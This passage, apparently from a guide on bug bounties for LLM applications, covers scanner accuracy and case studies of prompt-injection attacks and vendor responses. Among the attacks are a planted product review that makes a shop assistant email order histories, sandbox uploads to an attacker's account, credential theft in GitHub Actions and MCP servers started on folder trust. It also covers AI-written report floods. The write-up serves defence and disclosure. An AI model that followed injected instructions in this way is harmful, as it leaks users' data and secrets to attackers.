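| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Cross-site scripting | 63.6% | 72.7% |
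| PromptInject | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Latent injection | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Replay of training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The detector for misleading claims was wrong so consistently that reversing its answers would have made it 98% accurate. It and the verifier probably used different criteria for success. The default detector did better than the judge in four categories, including the replay of training data.

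Replacing every default detector with the judge added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the detectors where the judge helped most gave most of the benefit for much less. The first few replacements raised overall accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and further ones raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. In latent injection, the category most relevant to the shop, the judge improved accuracy by only two percentage points and cost the most to run, because the prompts are long. The shop might do better to keep the default detector there and have a person read the hits.

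These figures measure accuracy, not the share of reported hits that are real. If an attack works 2% of the time, a detector that never reports a hit is 98% accurate but misses every successful attack. The verifier agreed with a human, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 replies, and it wrongly reported a success more often than it missed one. Garak has also changed since the study. For example, its agent_breaker detector uses a judge model to decide whether an attack exploited an agent's tools.

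An older Fujitsu study shows how far different scanners can disagree. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested Garak and three other tools on four models and labeled over 1,000 replies by hand. They reported these results for jailbreaks of GPT-4o:

| Scanner | Number of prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
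|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval, from Meta | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

All four scanners tested the same model, so a result such as "GPT-4o fails 55% of jailbreaks" depends as much on the scanner as on GPT-4o. The tools used different prompts and detectors, so the table can't be used to rank them. Across the study, Garak's detectors misjudged up to 37% of replies in a category. In one case, Garak missed a successful jailbreak because it looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and the model left out the colon.

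The versions in that study are now two years old, but some of its advice on choosing a tool still makes sense. Brokman and colleagues recommended Garak for its wide range of ready-made attacks and PyRIT for experts who want to write their own, including attacks that span several messages. Giskard generated tests from a description of the application, so it would suit a single product like the shop assistant. CyberSecEval focused on models that write code.

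### The same trick in thousands of wordings

Even when every hit is real, the number of hits says little about the number of flaws. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a November study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested two tools that learn to write indirect prompt injections. PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The researchers then retrained the model to resist the attacks each tool had found, and tried three new attacks on the two retrained versions. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* gives some of the counts:

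| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 560 practice tasks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining, on 40 test tasks | 19 hijacked (47.5%) | 11 hijacked (27.5%) |

PISmith found far more successful attacks, yet the model trained on them was easier to hijack. He et al. attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns the most reward by using that trick again. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant words.

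The difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly due to chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups. Simple attacks had already worked on all 40 tasks, so the percentages overstate the general risk. The researchers don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap, and they haven't compared their automatic measure of variety with human judgment.

The PIPETTE system breaks successful attacks into recurring components and rewards the attacking model for successes those components don't explain. Agents trained on the results resisted nearly all ready-made attacks, but attackers who could revise their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

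Garak isn't one of the tools in this study, but researchers can make the same mistake with its hit log. Garak sends each prompt five times, so the 18 real hits in the earlier example could come from as few as four prompts. If all four use the same trick, a researcher who files a report for each hit would submit the same finding 18 times.

Grouping hits by technique is a better start, and it may be enough for a developer who wants to retrain a model. For a bounty, HackerOne's rule on duplicates groups hits by fix, so two tricks that the same check would stop count as one flaw. A single trick may also count as two findings if it leads to both a forbidden email and an improper refund, because the shop needs a separate check for each.

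### Turning a hit into a report

Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model has no failure modes without a policy. In a bounty program, the published scope serves as that policy. A prompt that makes the shop assistant swear may be a hit for Garak, but it isn't a finding if the shop doesn't reward reports of offensive answers.

The tester reads the reply in each of the 67 hits next to its prompt and discards the 49 false positives. For the other 18, she repeats the prompt by hand in a new conversation, without Garak's detector, and counts how often it works. Anthropic's rules, among others, require this kind of validation.

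Next she looks for the boundary each success crossed. Suppose in 11 of the 18 replies, the assistant only added "TEAPOT-4" to an answer she alone could see. In the other seven, a similar harmless instruction made it send a message to an address she owns but never registered with the shop. Those seven come from three prompts and two techniques, but all depend on the same missing check on the recipient.

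She still has to show harm to someone else, because so far she has attacked only her own account. With the shop's agreement, she plants the instruction in a review of the hidden test product, then asks about that product from her second account, as in the Burp test. A marker from that account's order history reaches her outside address in nine of 30 new conversations, and in none of 30 more without the planted review. The 30% success rate is below the 50% that OpenAI asks for, but the test shows that a customer's data could leak without the customer doing anything unusual.

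The one flaw she reports is that text in a product review can make the assistant email a customer's order history to an outsider. She includes the review, the question, the model version if she knows it and the times of all 60 conversations, and she suggests letting the assistant email only the customer's registered address. She mentions in one line that she found the first prompt with Garak.

She leaves out the scan's overall score and the 11 replies that only repeated a marker. If the shop has a feedback form for odd model behavior, she can send those replies there.

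## Reports on which vendors and researchers disagreed

Researchers earn no bounty for even a carefully tested finding if the vendor decides that someone else is at fault. The model's developer, the company that built the agent, the site that hosted the attacker's text and the user who gave permission may all have contributed, and each can blame the others.

### One finding and ten replies

Spira, Cohen and colleagues reported one flaw to eleven companies and projects (*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, 2026). When a user asks an agent to fetch a popular project or add-on by name, the model sometimes invents an address for it. An attacker who has already registered that address can feed the agent malicious instructions.

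The instructions worked in 20% to 65% of runs on coding tools such as Cursor and Gemini CLI, and in 40% to 100% of runs on personal assistants such as OpenClaw. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers put working copies of the real projects at the invented addresses, ran the malicious versions only on their own machines, and removed the copies afterward.

| Recipient | Reply in 2026 | Reason given |
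|---|---|---|
| GitHub, as a host of code | February 4: not eligible | Anyone may register an unused name. The risk comes from models and agents, and no GitHub control failed |
| Cline, a coding agent | March 4: may add warnings or guardrails | Hallucination and prompt injection are risks of any LLM use |
| Cursor, a coding agent | March 23: not eligible | The program excludes prompt injections such as "asking the AI to run untrusted instructions" |
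| Google | April 22: filed a bug | The product team will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | May 6: out of scope | The content of prompts and responses doesn't count without a verifiable security impact on a covered service |
| OpenClaw, an assistant | May 6: out of scope | A trusted operator installed the add-on, and the attack bypassed no login, approval, sandbox or similar control |
| Anthropic | May 7: closed as Informative | The program excludes hallucinations and hijacked dependencies, and the agents belong to other companies |
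| xAI, the developer of Grok | May 7: out of scope | Model issues go to a separate safety address |
| ClawHub, which hosts add-ons for OpenClaw | May 16: considering changes | ClawHub scans uploads, so a registered name isn't enough for an attack. Choosing the wrong name is the assistant's problem |
| NanoClaw, an assistant | May 23: not a vulnerability | The attack stayed inside the agent's isolated container |

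ZeroClaw, another assistant, had not replied when the paper appeared. None of the ten replies offered a bounty.

The attack works only if a model makes up an address, a site lets a stranger register it, an agent fetches it without checking, and an agent follows the instructions it finds there. Most recipients of a report control only one or two of these conditions, so a vendor can apply its own rules correctly and still leave the user unprotected.

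OpenAI's refusal is consistent with its rules. Its safety program covers attacks that hijack OpenAI's own agents, but the researchers' full tests ran the company's models only inside other companies' products. The same attack on ChatGPT Agent might have qualified if it worked at least half the time. Anthropic's public program does exclude hallucinations. Anthropic directed the researchers to an email address for model problems, but they had received no answer from that address when they published. Its paid program for model problems covers only universal jailbreaks, so the finding had little chance of a bounty there either.

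Cursor's reasoning is weaker. The user in this attack asks for a well-known project and the agent picks a stranger's copy, so she never asks it to run anything untrusted. Cursor's exclusion of prompt injection may still be broad enough to cover the report, but the example it quoted doesn't fit. OpenClaw's argument has the same problem, because the trusted operator meant to install something else.

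The product around the model strongly affects how often an agent invents addresses, though several replies treat this as a problem with the model. Spira and colleagues compared two versions of Cursor's command-line tool running the same Gemini model. The January version rarely searched for the project first and went to an invented address in 65% to 75% of runs. When the user made a direct request, the April version searched in 95% of runs and the error rate fell to 5.6%. When the request was worded differently, the April version still got the address wrong 90% of the time. The change may be unrelated to the researchers' report, but it shows that an agent's developer can prevent many of these errors without retraining the model.

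### A data leak that Anthropic first called a model safety issue

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had a similar disagreement with Anthropic in October 2025. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw in the sandbox where Claude runs code. By default, the sandbox could contact only a short list of approved websites, mostly for installing software, but the list included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads. A malicious document could therefore make Claude upload the user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a document, and Claude sent the contents of an earlier chat to the attacker.

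Rehberger reported the data exfiltration flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying that its policy excluded model safety issues. On October 30 it reversed the decision, confirmed that such flaws were in scope, and blamed the closure on a problem with its process.

Anthropic's documentation warned that Claude might be tricked into sending private information to outsiders, and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger objected that the fault was in the default network settings, and that users could reasonably assume a setting meant for installing software was safe. He summarized the distinction between safety and security as "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that network access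 was on by default on certain plans, so some of the people at risk had never chosen it.

Rehberger has the better argument. The model followed a stranger's instructions, but the data left because the sandbox allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. He proposed restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, which requires no change to the model. Anthropic's reversal implies that a warning in the documentation doesn't by itself put a flaw out of scope.

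The reversal settled where the report belonged, but Rehberger's post doesn't record a fix or a payment. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the same route worked in another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, in January 2026. The security company PromptArmor had built an attack that uploaded a user's files with the attacker's key. Oasis Security later described a longer attack that also uploaded data from Claude's default sandbox to an attacker's account. So Anthropic clearly didn't close the route everywhere at once after accepting the first report.

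The same mistake could happen again, because Anthropic's current rules don't mention prompt injection. A report titled "Sandbox can upload files to another customer's account" is harder to misfile than one titled "Claude obeys instructions in a document", though both describe the same attack.

### Three paid reports and no public advisory

Three vendors paid the researcher Aonan Guan for reporting one kind of attack, but none of them warned the public. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on AI agents in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a code project. The agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change. Guan found that such text could make Anthropic's agent publish the project's secret keys, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to test the other two vendors' agents.

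| Product | Bounty | What the vendor did | Vendor's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report | None published |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | $500 | Began exploring further restrictions | A "previously identified architectural limitation" |

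Anthropic graded the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.4 out of 10, but paid only $100, which looks odd for that grade. The company's later rules allow that amount for a report that leads only to a documentation change, but Anthropic changed the software too. Guan considers the change inadequate because an attacker can get the same keys with a different command. He recommends allowing the agent only the few tools it needs.

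GitHub's response changed more over time. It first closed the report as Informative, calling the flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then extracted code from the agent showing that GitHub had built a filter to keep keys away from the commands the agent runs. His attack bypassed the filter. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but maintained that it already knew about the limitation. The payment may therefore have been more a reward for a helpful report than an admission that he had found a new vulnerability.

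In April, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE or a public advisory. The vendors didn't respond to Lyons's questions, and their statements to Guan don't mention CVEs. Anthropic and GitHub most likely saw the attack as a known limit of the design, with no faulty version to name and no complete fix to announce. Google has said nothing that would suggest its reasons.

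This explanation doesn't fit the vendors' other decisions. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an earlier attack, CVE-2025-55284, in which text in a file made Anthropic's coding agent leak secrets. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reports that an attack that made GitHub Copilot edit its own configuration file became CVE-2025-53773. Prompt injection therefore doesn't rule out a CVE at either company. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also issued one for EchoLeak even though its customers had nothing to install.

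The case for an advisory is stronger for Guan's findings than for EchoLeak. Teams often pin their automated jobs to one version of a tool, so a change by the vendor doesn't reach them until they update. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. In the tool's documentation, Anthropic warns users to run it only on trusted changes and to require approval for outside contributors. A new user may read that warning, but someone who installed the tool a year ago has no particular reason to reread the documentation.

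An advisory could list the affected versions, explain which settings put a project at risk, and tell the project's owners to replace any keys that might have leaked, without claiming that an update solves the problem. The settings matter because GitHub normally withholds secrets from pull requests that outsiders submit from forks, as Guan acknowledges, but some projects turn this protection off.

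A vendor could reasonably delay an advisory while it works on a fix, since the details would also help attackers, but that reason weakens with time. Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025, and the public learned of the flaw from him in April 2026. Bounty program rules usually cover what the researcher may publish in much more detail than what the vendor must publish. Google's plan to publish its best-paid reports automatically wouldn't cover one that earned $1,337. Before a report closes, a researcher can ask whether the vendor will warn users of older versions and by what date. If the vendor won't, the researcher's own write-up may be the only warning those users get.

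### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

When a developer first opens a folder in Claude Code, she sees a dialog where she confirms that she created the project or trusts it. In May 2026, Utevsky argued in *TrustFall*, a report from the security company Adversa AI, that this dialog no longer gives her enough information. A project downloaded from a stranger can contain settings that start an MCP server as soon as she accepts, before the model has done anything. The server is an ordinary program with all of her access to the computer, so it can read her passwords and other projects.

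Anthropic declined the report. It holds that a user who trusts a folder agrees to everything in the project's configuration, including any MCP servers. On this view, a program would violate the security boundary if it ran before the user answered the trust prompt, but not if it ran after the user agreed.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but he objects that the user doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that a project's MCP settings could run code and offered to open the folder with those servers off. The newer dialog does neither. It says Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", although an MCP server can reach files anywhere on the machine.

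Other tools give users more information, as Utevsky's comparison shows:

| Tool | Warns about MCP servers | Lists each server | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

All four can start a stranger's program after one keypress. Utevsky concluded that this was a shared convention, which a researcher can't report to any single vendor. But his table shows that each vendor can improve its dialog independently. Gemini CLI users at least see the servers' names before they accept, so Google could argue that they consented more easily than Anthropic or GitHub could.

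Anthropic's treatment of a related setting also weakens its position. Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with exit as the default answer, if a project tries to turn off its usual permission checks. It shows no such warning when a project starts its own MCP server, even though the server doesn't depend on any decision by the model. Anthropic told Utevsky that the two settings concern different parts of the product and that the separate warning is an added layer of defense. This explains why that warning exists, but not why users need less information about the risk from MCP servers.

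The consent argument fails most clearly when there is no user to ask. Claude Code can run automatically on GitHub, where no dialog appears. Utevsky showed that a pull request containing an MCP server could start that server and read the job's secrets. Whoever set up the job may have trusted the project at the time, but could not have reviewed a stranger's pull request months later.

Anthropic has nevertheless applied its boundary consistently. It fixed these flaws, all of which let a project act without the user's answer:

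| Flaw | What a project could do |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start MCP servers before the dialog appeared |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the dialog through a setting |
| CVE-2026-40068 | Pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted |

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, reported the first of these, along with a flaw that exposed users' Anthropic keys. Rapid7 describes the third, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.84. Judging by this record, Anthropic is likely to treat code that runs without an accepted dialog as a vulnerability, but to consider it permitted once the user has accepted one, however little the dialog explained.

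Anthropic's documentation has since become more specific. As of November 2026, it describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some kinds of session skip it. The MCP reference page adds that a downloaded project cannot approve its own servers in a folder the user hasn't trusted. This protects users before they answer the trust dialog, but Utevsky's complaint is about what happens after they trust the folder. In version 2.1.129, which he tested, the project's own approval then took effect, so the user never saw a prompt about the server. A stronger rule would ignore a project's approval of its own servers even in a trusted folder.

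Meta, by contrast, improved its warnings after the Muse report in which the victim had to choose "allow". Under that approach, the vendor is still partly responsible when a user clicks "allow". Researchers also have a reason to report confusing dialogs, which they don't have under Anthropic's boundary.

The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports on another of Rehberger's attacks. A user asked for a summary of a web page, and in up to 80% of attempts the attacker's code ran on her machine. Anthropic told Rehberger that Claude Code was working as designed. Asking for a summary is much weaker evidence of consent than accepting a trust dialog, because the request doesn't suggest that the page's author may run programs.

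### Evidence that can reopen a closed report

Two of these vendors reversed an initial refusal. In both cases, the researcher could point to a specific control in the product that had failed. Rehberger identified a network restriction that let data out, and Guan identified a filter that let keys through. Where the refusals stood, the vendors could argue that none of their controls had failed. GitHub and OpenClaw gave this reason explicitly for the invented addresses, and Anthropic's defense of its trust dialog relies on the same argument. A named control gives a triager something specific to check, but two reversals are too few to prove a pattern, and Anthropic attributed its own to a process error.

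Suppose the shop rejects the report about the product review that leaked a customer's order history. The shop could argue that the customer agreed to let the assistant use her orders, that the rented model caused the leak, or that the email system worked as designed. The researcher can answer all three arguments with the same evidence. The customer asked only about a kettle, but the shop's server sent her orders to someone else's address, and the shop can prevent that without changing the model.

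She should also quote the rule that covers the harm and separate it from her opinion of what the rule should be. If the shop excludes every prompt injection regardless of its effect, the refusal may be correct under the rules even if her evidence is sound. She can then ask the shop to change its scope, but she can't expect payment for a flaw it had told researchers not to report.

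## curl, Google and HackerOne: handling a flood of invalid reports

Even a well-documented report can fail if nobody has time to read it. AI has made reports so easy to write that several programs closed or paused in 2026. The reports in this section concern all kinds of software, most of which doesn't contain a language model. They affect LLM applications because the same platforms, and often the same reviewers, also handle reports about those applications.

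Turso, a database company, ended its bounty in May 2026. According to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, Turso estimated that a bad report takes about a minute to generate and hours to read, understand and answer. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that HackerOne's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier. Bugcrowd's queues once grew by more than 334% in three weeks.

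### curl without a bounty

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and phones, cars and game consoles all contain it. Its maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. The founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers went from spending under 7 hours per confirmed vulnerability to spending more than 20.

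Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. He blamed AI-written "slop", a decline in reports that people seemed to have written themselves, and reporters who argued for an inflated severity but wouldn't help with a fix. He had tried milder measures in May 2025, when, according to Willison (2025), he began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent slop. Bad reports had become harder to recognize. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes long, plausible submissions from people who pass his questions to a chatbot and paste in its answers.

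The number of reports fell at first, then rose to a record:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1 | Rewards stop, and reports move from HackerOne to GitHub |
| March 1 | Reports return to HackerOne, still without rewards |
| April | The confirmed share is back to about 15% |
| May | curl receives more than one report a day |
| July | curl accepts no vulnerability reports for a month |
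| October 26 | Reports of low and medium severity move to a public page |

The move to GitHub failed for practical reasons. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) complains that GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports, and that his team couldn't publish invalid reports, label them or write notes that the reporter couldn't see.

In Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of that post, gives the confirmed share as 15% to 16%. But volume had risen too. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, put it at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. A rough calculation from his figures, with 2024 set at 100 reports, shows the effect on the maintainers:

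| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Spring 2026 | 450 | 68 | 382 |

The share of good reports recovered, but the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities doubled again. Many of these were still useful, since about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the almost seven years it paid for them.

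Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improved reports than the end of the bounty. HackerOne dates the surge in AI-driven reports to February 2026, when more capable models came out, and maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Dropping the rewards may have driven away some careless reporters, but it clearly didn't keep volume down.

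The July break went well for the maintainers. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) recalls no emergency and one report sent to him by private email, which he ignored. He says nobody knows yet whether attackers benefited. A shop that holds customers' orders and addresses could hardly take the same risk, because a leak reported on July 1 would stay open until August.

Handling minor flaws in public lets outsiders help assess and fix them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg accepts that attackers can also read what is made public, so he limits the practice to flaws of low and medium severity. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. This approach suits open-source code, which volunteers can inspect and repair, better than the shop assistant, which only the shop can fix.

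### Two pauses with different causes

In March 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund through which software companies paid for flaws found in open-source projects. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund had awarded more than $1.5 million, 80% of it to people who found flaws and 20% to work on fixing them. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was changing the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. The fund had paid for curl's bounties. It had also paid for those of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, which stopped when the fund paused, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

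On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language and the web framework Angular. It gave a different reason for its pause, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Help Net Security reports. Google didn't publish what share of the reports were valid.

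Several routes stayed open:

- Google still handles reports that arrived before October 1.
- Its cloud program may accept flaws in some open-source code that affects Google Cloud products.
- Researchers can send findings to Google's other bounty programs, or earn money for security improvements through its Patch Rewards Program.

Google named only product vulnerabilities in the pause, so reports about repository settings and the software supply chain apparently remain eligible. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

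A program with too many invalid reports can reduce its workload by filtering them. Filtering won't help a project whose reports are mostly valid, because that project needs more people to write fixes. In 2026, curl had both problems at once.

curl's collapse in quality was not typical of HackerOne as a whole. In April 2026 HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions had grown by 76% in a year while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. The company was announcing a service for validating reports, so it had an interest in stressing both growth and real danger. Stenberg published a comparison from HackerOne in which reports to similar open-source projects, including Node.js, stayed flat or fell slightly during 2025. Yet the Node.js team found that low-quality reports had become unmanageable over the winter holidays. A flat total can hide a drop in quality, and part of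 the holiday surge may have come after the period that HackerOne compared.

### Can a language model recognize an invalid report?

A bug bounty program that receives AI-written reports might hope to use AI to reject the bad ones. The November 2025 study *From Reviewers' Lens* tested this on 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports from 316 programs. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model than GPT-5 or DeepSeek, on four-fifths of the reports. They then tested all three models on the rest, giving GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of each report and asking for a verdict.

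| Model | Correct verdicts | Invalid reports recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 44% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 88% | 43% |

GPT-5's 82% accuracy was lower than the 86% it would have scored by calling every report valid. It missed nearly three-quarters of the invalid reports that a bug bounty program would want to filter out.

GPT-5 recognized 86% of invalid information disclosure reports when it could compare them with similar past cases, up from 29%. The researchers sorted rejected reports of this type by the reason for rejection, such as a harmless version number or a test password. For each new report, software retrieved up to three similar old ones with their outcomes and any reasons for rejection. Adding the program's list of eligible products lowered GPT-5's overall accuracy, probably because a list of web addresses is little help in judging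 whether a flaw is real.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 reports of which 250 are valid, matching HackerOne's 25%:

| | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid reports it rejects, out of 750 | 220 | 642 |
| Valid reports it rejects, out of 250 | 32 | 27 |
| Reports left for a person to read | 748 | 331 |

With past cases, the model would remove two-thirds of the work but also discard about one in nine valid reports. A program that filters this way needs an easy way to appeal, or at least a person who rereads a sample of the rejections.

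The study has several limits. It used public reports, which are mostly valid, unlike those in a typical queue. The test with past cases covered only one type of flaw, and the models couldn't see screenshots or videos. The study also didn't separate AI-written reports from others, so its results don't show how well a model would catch slop. A new program for an LLM application would have few past cases to retrieve, but it could start with examples of reports it excludes, such as a leaked system prompt that contains no secret.

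The researchers also looked for bias among human reviewers in 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome, and in 25% the reporter with the lower reputation did. Favoritism is one explanation, but accepted reports raise a reporter's reputation, so some link would exist even if reviewers were fair. Similar text can also describe different risks. In one pair, both reports showed that an attacker could load a site inside a hidden frame and trick visitors into clicking. Kubernetes rejected its report, saying that no sensitive action was possible on its site.

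### What the remedies prevent, and what they miss

Many programs now insist on a proof of concept, also called a reproducer. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub asks researchers to invest in a working proof of concept before they submit. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that slop reports cannot contain a good one. This was a reasonable test while AI tools were inventing functions that didn't exist, but it no longer removes every weak report. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

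| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% share of vulnerabilities isn't directly comparable with the 15% in April, because curl had since raised its standard for low-severity flaws. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, so the reports were mostly accurate about the code but too often labeled its faults as security flaws.

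A reproducer shows that software does something unexpected, but a reviewer must still decide whether that harms anyone. For example, a script might get the shop assistant to recite its system prompt every time, but many programs don't reward that flaw. The shop could ask that the script also show harm, for example by retrieving a marker from the researcher's second account.

**Shorter reports** save reading time. In April 2026 Google told researchers on its Android and Chrome programs that the best reports contain only a reproducer and the files needed to check the flaw and pass it to the right team. Stenberg asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining the problem and its harm in a few sentences. He thinks anyone who can't do this doesn't understand the problem well enough to report it. A chatbot could write that paragraph too, but a false claim takes less time to read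 when it is short.

Some programs accept reports only from researchers with a track record. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a researcher's past reports. From February 19, researchers with no score could no longer submit through HackerOne and had to contact the security team on Slack. This stops throwaway accounts, but a newcomer with a serious finding may give up. HackerOne's own requirement, in place since the summer of 2026, is milder. Researchers must verify their identity before reporting to a bounty program, while unpaid disclosure programs remain open to everyone. Verification doesn't require past success, but it makes it harder for banned researchers to return under a new name.

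Paying less for minor flaws is another option. GitHub now gives branded merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings that lead it to improve its code or documentation. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, argues in Computer Weekly that a larger supply of findings should lower their price. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered Microsoft's bounties, replies that any payment may be enough to attract cheap AI labor. curl received a record volume of reports while paying nothing, which supports Moussouris. Lower rewards for minor flaws may still steer skilled people toward serious ones. Stenberg rejected charging reporters an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

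HackerOne and the software company Elastic have automated the first review of reports. HackerOne's agents close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action, and now process close to half of its reports. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. Lee writes that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but gives no error rates. HackerOne has roughly kept pace with incoming reports, processing about 2.4 times as many in October as a year earlier.

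Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes a system that reviews a report for about $2 and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time, after calibration on 3,300 real reports. Like GPT-5's 82%, that figure means little unless the mix of reports is known, so a company that buys or builds such a system should ask how many valid reports it rejects.

Automated review carries an extra risk for LLM applications because a report on prompt injection normally contains a working prompt injection. A model that reads the report might follow those instructions, and a dishonest reporter could deliberately include some aimed at the reviewing model. The shop's review agent should treat the report as untrusted text and should not be able to approve payments or open other people's reports.

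### HackerOne's rules on AI

pwnkit's audit of HackerOne programs carries the date May 6, 2026, yet describes a change to HackerOne's rules on May 11. Either the project edited the page later or one of the dates is wrong. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* confirms the audit's central claim about penalties, but differs from it on some points.

The code permits and encourages AI at every stage, from learning to writing the report. It attaches these conditions:

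- A person must investigate and confirm each finding before submission. Fully autonomous "hackbots" may not submit reports.
- HackerOne closes a report as "Not Applicable" if it has no proof of concept, relies only on a video, or describes something the reviewer can't reproduce.
- Invented technical details and unverified claims are violations, and so is a repeated pattern of inflated severity.
- The person who runs a hackbot can collect the bounty, but is responsible for everything it does.

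Individual programs can be stricter, and some ban automated tools altogether.

HackerOne penalizes large-scale submission of low-quality or unverified reports with a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent ban. It reserves the right to impose a harsher penalty, but the code doesn't support the audit's warning that a single complaint about quality leads to a final warning. One honest mistake is more likely to get a report marked "Not Applicable". The audit also describes a new category of member for companies that run automated tools, which the code doesn't mention.

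A report of a prompt injection that works only some of the time is particularly at risk of failing the reproduction rule, so its success count belongs near the top.

### How a tool that is usually wrong can produce mostly valid reports

AI also finds serious flaws quickly. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes a system that he and a partner, JD, used to find 126 vulnerabilities in five months. According to tl;dr sec's *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity*, programs rated 88 of them High or Critical and confirmed 89% of all 126 as real. The largest single bounty was $15,000. One finding was a Western Union service that returned a customer's personal data to anyone who supplied a phone number.

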